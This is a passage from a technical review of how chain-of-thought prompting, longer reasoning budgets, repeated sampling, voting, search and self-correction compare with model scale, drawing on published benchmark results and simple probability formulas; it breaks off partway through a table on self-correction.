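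On many tasks, chain-of-thought prompting helps little at any scale. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) found that the gains are confined mostly to mathematics and logic. Wei and colleagues' early results had suggested the same. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the three PaLM models gained 5.1, 2.7 and 1.8 points, from smallest to largest, and GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters lost 6 points. If a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know, the model cannot derive that fact by writing more.

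Chain-of-thought prompting can also help small models. On a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible, it raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy from 55% to 75% and the largest model's from 81% to 95%. The task involves recalling which sport a person plays and which sport an action belongs to, then comparing the two. A model that fails at longer mathematics problems can still complete such a short chain of reasoning.

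### Chains that made larger models more biased

Chain-of-thought prompting can have unwanted effects that grow with scale. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave models questions that invited a stereotype but contained too little information to answer, so the right choice was always an option such as "not known". They compared direct answers with answers given after the phrase "Let's think step by step".

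In three GPT-3 models tuned the same way, chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on the CrowS-Pairs test by 6, 14 and 29 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On StereoSet, accuracy fell by 4, 10 and 31 points. BBQ did not follow this trend, as accuracy rose by 15 and 21 points in the two smaller models and fell by 5 in the largest.

Shaikh and colleagues then repeated the tests on Google's open Flan models. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the smallest model, with 80 million parameters, by an average of 13 points. It generally lowered the scores of models with 250 million parameters or more, by about 5 points on average, and the loss grew with size before levelling off. On reasoning tests, by contrast, the same models' accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose with size, but stayed below their accuracy with direct answers.

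The researchers read chains that had switched a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, from an acceptable output to a harmful one. In the stereotype tests, 37% of these chains contained invented details that made an ambiguous question look answerable. Writing out steps tends to lead towards a definite conclusion, which helps in arithmetic but is harmful when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

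Post-training also mattered, and it largely removed the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on the stereotype tests without any change in model size. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, shared the same underlying model but differed in the reinforcement learning that followed. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered text-davinci-002's scores by about 18 points on average. It raised text-davinci-003's average by about 2 points, though it still did harm in a third of the settings.

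### Why smaller models now benefit

In 2022 the stated threshold for gains from chain-of-thought prompting was about 100 billion parameters. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He et al., 2023), a survey of the field, put it at about 10 billion. In Xin's experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters carried chains through 24 steps with 85% accuracy. These figures come from different tasks, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

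Developers now train small models on far more text than before. The models that Ruan and colleagues collected include BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters trained on 0.37 trillion tokens, and a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the Llama-3 model scored 66%. On HumanEval, BLOOM scored 12% and the Llama-3 model scored 38%. MMLU and HumanEval were the two tests that best predicted performance with chain-of-thought prompting.

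The content of the training data has changed too. Yu and colleagues report that models trained on computer code gain more from chain-of-thought prompting, and that training models to follow instructions also seems to help, perhaps because the instruction data include worked solutions. Some developers deliberately add worked solutions to the training data, and some train small models on chains of thought written by stronger models.

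Post-training mattered most near the threshold. Using a chain of thought, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 3% of Xin's 24-swap problems before post-training and 45% after. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% before and 85% after, so pre-training alone had made its steps reliable.

The fall looks much smaller when measured in training compute. Xin notes that every Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, an open model family, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens and wrote correct steps in 20% of cases. The Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters did so in 22%. The OLMo 2 model is more than ten times as large, but by the same rule the two took similar amounts of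 compute, about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for OLMo 2 and 1.3 × 10²³ for Qwen3.

Better data has probably also reduced the training compute needed for useful chains of thought. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from a family trained on synthetic text, used about one-seventeenth of BLOOM's compute, by Ruan and colleagues' figures. It scored 58% on MMLU and 49% on HumanEval, well above BLOOM on both. These scores predict that a model will gain from chain-of-thought prompting but do not measure the gain, and a developer can choose synthetic data that resemble the tests. Even so, a limit on training compute set in 2022 at the amount then needed for useful chains of thought would not have stopped later models from reaching that level of ability.

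## Longer reasoning at different model sizes

A reasoning model can try an approach, check the result against the question, and try something else if the check fails. A short chain of thought leaves little room for this.

Developers let users control reasoning length in different ways. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models with published weights, both trained to respond to a line such as "Reasoning: high" in their instructions. A higher effort level makes the average chain longer. The Qwen3 models have a thinking budget instead. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), software stops the reasoning at a length the user has chosen and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far.

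Suppose that each approach a strong model tries has a 20% chance of solving a problem, that each approach a weak model tries has a 2% chance, and that both models always recognise a correct solution. After ten approaches, the strong model solves 89% of problems and the weak one solves 18%. After twenty, they solve 99% and 33%. Going from one approach to ten adds 69 points for the strong model and 16 for the weak one, but going from ten to twenty adds 10 and 15. Longer reasoning therefore helps the strong model more at first and the weak model more later, at least in percentage points.

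Real models also fail to recognise correct solutions. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which a model reached the right answer, then abandoned it for a longer, incorrect line of reasoning. Accuracy usually rises with output length at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

Larger models may also use their tokens better. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared pairs of models from the same family on questions that the larger model solved far more often over ten runs. Another model then compared their chains of thought. The larger models more often used the constraints in a question to rule out approaches and check their steps, while the smaller ones relied more on trial and error. But the prompt told the comparing model which answer was right and asked why the model that gave it had succeeded, so the method could not reveal anything that the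 smaller models did better.

### Two models with a ninefold difference in training compute

The two gpt-oss models allow an unusually direct test of the effect of training compute. OpenAI released them on the same day and describes one post-training procedure for both. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates, which put the larger model's training compute at about nine times the smaller one's. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller one uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and the larger one uses 5.1 billion, so the larger model needs only about 1.4 times as much inference compute per token.

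Ruiloba Portilla plotted the models' scores against the number of tokens they used. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

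He suggests that task difficulty explains the difference. The larger model tended to have the advantage on tests that Epoch AI's index rates as harder, though the two rankings did not match exactly. The example of repeated approaches predicts this pattern, because the small model is still near the bottom of its curve on hard problems, while the large model has already reached the flat part of its curve on easier ones.

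The slopes are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Ruiloba Portilla's charts show three effort levels, but he calculated each slope from only two, low and high. A ratio of slopes is also very sensitive to errors in the denominator when the denominator is small. If the larger model gains 10 points and the smaller one gains 2 over the same increase in tokens, the ratio is 5. An error of up to one point in the smaller model's gain could put the ratio anywhere from 3.3 to 10.

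OpenAI published its own scores for both models. The table compares their scores at low and high effort. The models had no tools on AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, gives partial credit, so log-odds are not a suitable measure for it.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gain in points (20b, 120b) | Gain in log-odds (20b, 120b) |
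|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% → 91.7% | 50.4% → 92.5% | 54.6, 42.1 | 2.93, 2.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% → 60.7% | 47.9% → 62.4% | 23.3, 14.5 | 0.95, 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% → 71.5% | 67.1% → 80.1% | 14.7, 13.0 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% → 10.9% | 5.2% → 14.9% | 6.7, 9.7 | 1.03, 1.16 |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0% → 10.8% | 22.8% → 30.0% | 1.8, 7.2 | – |

Longer reasoning was a substitute for scale on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and a complement on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench Hard. On GPQA Diamond, it could be either, depending on how the gains are measured. On AIME 2025 with tools, longer reasoning raised the smaller model's score from 57.5% to 98.7% and the larger model's from 72.9% to 97.9%. Because the smaller model caught up, longer reasoning was a substitute there however the gains are measured, although the final difference of 0.8 points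 is too small to show that the smaller model was better.

Difficulty explains most of this pattern, but it explains the SWE-bench Verified results less well. The larger model solved under half of the problems at low effort, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet it gained less than the smaller one. The comparison also matches the models by effort level, and the same level can produce chains of different lengths in each.

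### Thinking and non-thinking modes in Qwen3

The Qwen3 family covers a wider range of sizes, and users can switch each model between thinking and non-thinking modes. Yang and colleagues report the following scores, with the non-thinking score first. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's.

| Parameters | AIME 2025 | Gain | MATH-500 | Gain | GPQA Diamond | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
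| 0.6 billion | 2.6% → 15.1% | 12.5 | 55.2% → 77.6% | 22.4 | 22.9% → 27.9% | 5.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 9.8% → 36.8% | 27.0 | 73.0% → 93.4% | 20.4 | 28.6% → 40.1% | 11.5 |
| 4 billion | 19.1% → 65.6% | 46.5 | 84.8% → 97.0% | 12.2 | 41.7% → 55.9% | 14.2 |
| 8 billion | 20.9% → 67.3% | 46.4 | 87.4% → 97.4% | 10.0 | 39.3% → 62.0% | 22.7 |
| 14 billion | 23.3% → 70.4% | 47.1 | 90.0% → 96.8% | 6.8 | 54.8% → 64.0% | 9.2 |
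| 32 billion | 20.2% → 72.9% | 52.7 | 88.6% → 97.2% | 8.6 | 54.6% → 68.4% | 13.8 |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 24.7% → 81.5% | 56.8 | 91.2% → 98.0% | 6.8 | 62.9% → 71.1% | 8.2 |

The rows are ordered by total parameters. By the rule of six, the 32-billion-parameter model took the most pre-training compute, because the largest model uses only 22 billion parameters per token.

On AIME, larger models gain more from thinking. The gain rises from 12.5 points in the smallest model to 56.8 in the largest. It also rises from 1.9 to 2.6 in log-odds, and the share of errors removed rises from 13% to 75%. Most of the increase in points comes before 4 billion parameters, and the gain hardly changes between 4 and 14 billion.

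On MATH-500, by contrast, the gain in points falls from 22.4 to 6.8, largely because of a ceiling effect. In log-odds, the gain rises from 1.0 in the smallest model to 1.8 at 4 billion parameters, then varies between 1.2 and 1.7. On GPQA Diamond, the gain peaks at 8 billion parameters in both points and log-odds, partly because, without thinking, that model scored lower than the 4-billion-parameter one.

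On AIME, the gain from longer reasoning changes with model size in opposite directions in the two families, probably because the families cover different parts of the curve. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b scored higher than any Qwen3 model did without thinking, and at high effort both gpt-oss models were close to the maximum score.

The small Qwen3 models learned to reason differently from the large ones, which complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues trained the two largest models in the table with reinforcement learning, but trained the other five on the outputs of those larger models. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2025 score from 42.8% to 55.5%. Further training with a larger model as the teacher instead raised it to 65.5%, in about a tenth of the computing time. Without larger models to learn from, the small ones would probably have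 gained less from thinking, and the gains would have appeared to grow more with model size.

Non-thinking mode also includes some reasoning, so the table compares long reasoning with short reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 153 tokens per GSM8K problem in non-thinking mode, compared with 744 in thinking mode at similar accuracy.

Long reasoning helps only if the model finishes it. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on GSM8K without thinking and 18.0% with it, because 98.6% of its thinking runs hit the limit. *The Coupling Tax* reports a slightly wider gap for a newer model with 27 billion parameters, but at a limit of 512 tokens, so the two results do not show how the gap changes with model size.

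Small models can also fail to stop reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that 4-billion-parameter models from Qwen3 and its successor, Qwen3.5, kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable share of prompts, while larger models in those families stopped much more reliably. The researchers had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, so training method may matter here as much as size.

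### Newer models at very large token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These budgets count everything a model reads and writes, including tool output, so they cover longer work in a scaffold as well as longer reasoning.

Newer models generally gain more from large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released in November 2025 gained more at high budgets than earlier models did. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount.

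McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, defined a plateau as a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest of six models plateaued earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving towards the limit of 10 million tokens, though the sample had only 12 problems. On 71 shorter cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

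Models can also plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, the oldest and newest of five models both stopped improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared unable to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the gains as time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 6. At the frontier, the horizon grew from about 2 hours to 14, which is far more hours but a similar factor of 7. AISI's trend across a year of releases is stronger evidence that this factor tends to grow with newer models, because the trend was about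 60% steeper at the larger budget.

These comparisons are between models with different release dates, and developers may have trained the newer ones specifically to work for longer. Ruiloba Portilla's results were more mixed. When he grouped models by half-year of release, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally increased over time, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. He concludes that the effect of training compute on either quantity is still unclear.

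A model that runs out of tokens may not have needed more of them. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. But success on Cybench barely rose as the simulated budget increased, which suggests that many of those runs were stuck.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

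McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful once any of its submissions is correct, so their curves cannot show longer work making results worse. When they instead scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduced tasks designed to reveal such failures, and on some of them accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The same models remained accurate on standard arithmetic tests. In the same paper, longer reasoning did little harm on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so the weaknesses that appear with model size are evidently different from those that appear with longer reasoning.

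The smaller gpt-oss model also lost accuracy on two tests where the larger one did not. From medium to high effort, gpt-oss-20b fell from 42.6% to 38.0% on Tau-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, and from 12.9% to 10.8% on HealthBench Hard. The larger model improved slightly on the first and by 3.1 points on the second. Comparing only low and high effort would miss both declines, although differences this small could be noise.

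Longer reasoning often does little to improve accuracy on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models and found little or no improvement in most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and some models made up more facts. Gemini 2.5 improved when its reasoning budget was raised from the lowest levels, but mainly because those levels had cut its reasoning short. The result may not hold for every newer model, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports better scores on knowledge tests at higher effort.

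### Where longer reasoning can replace size

Smaller models can narrow the gap with larger ones most on problems where the question contains most of the necessary information and the model can check its work. DeepSeek's V4 family fits this pattern. According to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), DeepSeek says the smaller V4-Flash approaches V4-Pro on reasoning when given a larger thinking budget, but remains behind on some tasks that require extensive knowledge or complex agent work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, V4-Flash has a rating of 3289 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and V4-Pro has 3348.

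In competition mathematics, scale increases the gain from longer reasoning only among models too weak to use the extra tokens well. Once a model can solve many of the problems, longer reasoning closes much of its gap to a larger model. Results in programming are mixed. The smaller gpt-oss model also closed most of the gap on SWE-bench Verified, but results on SciCode favoured the larger model.

Among stronger models, scale and longer reasoning complement each other most clearly on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which require both expert knowledge and difficult reasoning. Successive model releases show a similar pattern on long cybersecurity tasks, but no study has yet used these tasks to compare models that differ only in training compute.

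## Repeated sampling, voting and search

Extra inference compute can also go into many separate attempts instead of one long one. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the strong model (p = 0.2) solves 89% of problems with ten attempts, and the weak model (p = 0.02) solves 87% with 100. More attempts can therefore make up for a smaller model, provided its p is above zero and a perfect verifier picks out the correct attempt. By the formula, the weak model needs about 11 times as many attempts to match the strong one, so it is cheaper if each attempt costs less than an eleventh as much.

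### How far coverage rises

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tests, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The last column of this table applies the formula as if every problem in a test were equally hard for the model.

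| Model and test | One sample | Many samples | Formula, if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | over 99% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) | over 99% |

The gains are large, but far smaller than the formula implies, because p varies between problems. A model with an average p of 2% might always solve one problem in fifty and never solve the rest, so more samples would add nothing.

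Sometimes p is effectively zero. Eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Size alone does not explain the failure, because Gemma-2B, which is much smaller than the largest Pythia model, solved some of the problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Within a model family, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples had similar shapes, but larger models reached a given coverage with fewer samples. Raising coverage from one level to another took roughly the same multiple of samples at every size. A smaller model can therefore match a larger one's coverage by increasing its number of samples by a roughly constant factor.

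Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute each sample takes. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute, which gives the small model roughly nine samples for each one from the large model. The small model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs. The large model was almost always ahead on CodeContests, evidently because the small model's lower chance of success per sample outweighed its savings in compute.

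### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct sample exists, even if nobody could pick it out. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of wrong ones. A sample is right with probability p, and it is wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Weak model (p = 0.02) | Strong model (p = 0.2) |
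|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 5% | 29% | 83% |
| 10% | 17% | 71% |

This formula does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it does not make a passing answer more likely to be right. If f is above about 8%, the weak model with unlimited samples is right less often than the strong model with a single unchecked attempt.

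The table also shows that whether sampling complements scale depends on the quality of the verifier. With f = 5%, unlimited sampling adds 27 points for the weak model and 63 for the strong one. With a perfect verifier, it adds 98 and 80, so sampling becomes a substitute for scale. In log-odds, an imperfect verifier helps both models equally, because it multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by 1/f regardless of the initial ratio.

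*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval. It used the benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against HumanEval+, a stricter version with many hidden tests. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the stricter tests more often, and across several model families the failure rate fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. Some of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples. Results on MBPP+, another programming benchmark, were similar.

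Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if the tests catch an equal share of every model's wrong programs. A weak model writes fewer correct programs, so wrong ones make up a larger share of those that pass. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests, so better tests would let small models gain more.

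Wrong answers can also be worse than no answer. With f = 5%, the weak model's accepted answers contain 0.41 right ones for each wrong one, so using them does net harm if a hidden bug does more than 0.41 times as much harm as a correct program does good. For the strong model, the threshold is five times. When Stroebl and colleagues included such harm, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero, even if computing was free. Problems with no accepted answer after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

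Formal mathematics avoids this problem, since a proof checker does not accept false proofs. Rejecting a correct answer is usually less serious than accepting a wrong one, because the model can try again. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct, which slows sampling but does not make the accepted answers wrong.

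### Voting

When no verifier is available, a user can take the model's most common answer. The right answer must get more votes than any other answer, but it does not need a majority. If 40% of samples are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many answers, a large enough vote will almost always be right, but if 45% agree on the same wrong answer, it will almost always be wrong.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that accuracy under voting approaches a limit exponentially fast as votes are added. The limit is the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. They proved a similar result for votes weighted by a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. Weighting raises the limit if the reward model tends to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.

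Voting thus amplifies the model's existing tendency. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among 11 samples raises the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time to 75%, and lowers that of a model that is right 40% of the time to 25%. On hard questions, voting therefore helps more as models get larger. On easy questions, a strong model has little left to gain, so a weak one can catch up.

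Brown and colleagues found a very large gap between how often a model produced a right answer and how often that answer was chosen. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the biggest improvement from voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model produced right answers to nearly every problem, but on many problems they were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model did not rank them first.

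Wu and colleagues compared model sizes at equal inference compute. On GSM8K, smaller Pythia models were more accurate at low compute, where they could generate more answers for voting, but their accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook them. Llemma models, which specialise in mathematics, showed the same pattern on MATH, where the 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the 34-billion-parameter one until it had used 128 samples. The larger model is therefore the better choice when compute is unlimited, though users with modest compute may never reach the point where it overtakes the smaller one.

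A better search method can move the limit. Wu and colleagues used a reward model to score partial solutions and gave the promising ones more continuations. The small Llemma model with this search beat the large one with ordinary majority voting at every budget. The large model could use the same search, so the result reflects differences in method as well as size.

Some search methods do worse than majority voting. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares strategies on AIME and GPQA Diamond using eight open models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters. It recommends majority voting when compute is plentiful. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial answers at once, and its accuracy stayed flat or fell as that number increased. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B scored 83% with voting and 33% with beam search.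 Text that is probable under the model is not necessarily correct, so searching more widely for it may not help.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to post-training. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer chains and 22% of its shorter ones, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, was right in 58% of both. Their main table compares the strategies with one another but has no single-answer baseline, so it does not show whether the gain from voting grows with model size.

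### Counting the cost of training

A comparison at equal inference compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included it. The paper compared a PaLM 2 model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, on 500 problems from MATH. The small model could search, using a reward model that scored each step, or revise its answers repeatedly. The researchers had fine-tuned it for these tasks. The large model gave one answer to each problem.

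If the large model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same text, it costs M times as much both to train and to run. For the small model to use the same total compute, it must multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 appears because each token takes three times as many operations in training as in inference. With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give these budgets.

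| R | Inference compute for the small model, per unit it would normally use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Using less compute to train a model leaves more for answering questions, but the more questions the model has to answer, the less extra compute each one gets.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 samples. Extra inference generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems or when R was low, but the larger model generally did better on hard problems or when R was high. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little at any budget.

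The formula predicts this pattern, since search cannot select a solution that the model almost never writes. Repeated revision worked best on easier problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the best of N independent samples with as little as a quarter of the compute, though Snell and colleagues did not count the compute they used to estimate difficulty.

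Later, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model with a tuned search strategy scored higher on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 than a 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model using only chain of thought. This result is relevant to someone who wants to match a given large model, but it does not show which model gains more from search, because only the small model used it.

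### The cost of memory

All these comparisons count only arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that this makes small models look more efficient than they are. To write each new token, a model rereads stored values for all the earlier tokens in the same attempt, so the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the attempt's length. Chips fetch data much more slowly than they do arithmetic, so in long chains this reading takes more time than the arithmetic.

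Using a smaller model reduces the memory needed for these stored values by much less than it reduces the number of parameters. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes and Qwen3-32B needs 8, although the larger model has over fifty times as many parameters. A server can also read the parameters once for many requests, but each attempt has its own stored values.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family on AIME 2024, assuming a perfect verifier. Sampling small models many times was the most efficient way to reach high accuracy when they counted only arithmetic, but a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient once they included memory access. Below that size, extra compute was better used to move to a larger model than to add attempts or lengthen chains. The threshold differs between model families, and was 7 billion parameters for Qwen models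 distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

By the rule of six, training Qwen3-14B on 36 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People who could not use a model that large could still sample a smaller one, but they would need more computing resources for each correct answer. Software changes could reduce this disadvantage. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that small models became competitive over a wider range of budgets when each new token drew on only the most relevant stored values. They also note that small models may suit people using their own hardware, where memory is limited and each read of the parameters serves few requests.

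### Training small models to be sampled

A developer who plans to sample a model many times can take that into account when training it. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text, a practice known as overtraining.

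Repeated sampling shifts the best use of compute much further toward smaller models trained on more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. It fixed separate budgets for training and inference, so a smaller model could train on more tokens and then draw more samples. It counted a problem as solved if any sample was right.

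On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3% of the problems, while the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9%. With a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the larger model could train on about 21 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on over 3,000. The inference budget allowed about 2 samples from the larger model and about 27 from the smaller one.

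The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though on some tasks both kinds of model solved very few problems. On a set of simple arithmetic reasoning questions, the overtrained models scored 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the others. On the three tasks that Roberts and colleagues checked after fine-tuning, the overtrained models still did better, but the scaling laws predicted a somewhat lower optimal amount of overtraining.

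These models had equal training compute but gained very different amounts from sampling, so training compute does not determine the gain, even within one family trained on one dataset. A developer can choose a model's size to increase the gain. The evidence is limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters and to perfect verification. Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP but trained no model with more than 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With an imperfect verifier or a vote, a small model's lower accuracy per sample would be a greater disadvantage.

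### Combining and voting on steps

Choosing one complete answer discards the correct parts of the others. Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, had a model write a set of solutions and then, over several rounds, read several at a time and write improved ones. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as much larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics and programming tests. The method needs no outside verifier, but the model has to identify which parts of a solution are sound. This is easiest when the steps are short and the model can check them from the text.

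If people can divide a task into separate steps, the model can vote on each one before moving to the next. Suppose each sample picks the right step 99% of the time and the same wrong step otherwise, and a program keeps sampling until one option leads by k votes. The wrong option then wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With a lead of four votes, that is about one in 96 million, so the model would complete a million steps without an error about 99% of the time. Without voting, its chance would be pⁿ, as in a chain of thought, which is practically zero for a million steps.

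A weaker model that is right 90% of the time would need a lead of eight votes to do almost as well as the stronger model. It would use about ten samples per step, compared with the stronger model's four or so, so ten times the error rate requires only about two and a half times as many samples. Voting on steps is a powerful substitute for scale when the right step is the most common choice, but it makes an error almost certain when a wrong step is more common.

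*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. The version with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a lighter version of GPT-4.1, chose one move at a time and completed the puzzle without a mistake. But people had divided the task into steps, and the prompt contained the strategy for choosing each move, so the model had to follow a known procedure very reliably but did not have to discover one. Most long tasks, such as research or building a large program, do not come with a list of short steps, and voting on each step cannot help a model that is too weak to find the steps.

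## Self-correction and tool use

Self-correction and tool use feed information back to the model, such as a criticism of its draft or the output of a search, unlike plain repeated sampling, where each attempt is independent. The gain depends on whether the model needed that information and how well it uses it.

### Finding an error and repairing it

To correct itself, a model has to notice that an answer is wrong and then produce a better one, while leaving its right answers alone. Suppose its first answer is right with probability a. It recognises a share d of its wrong answers and repairs a share r of those. It also suspects a share f of its right answers and spoils a share b of those. One round of self-correction then changes its accuracy by

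(1 − a) × d × r − a × f × b

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (a) | 40% | 90% |
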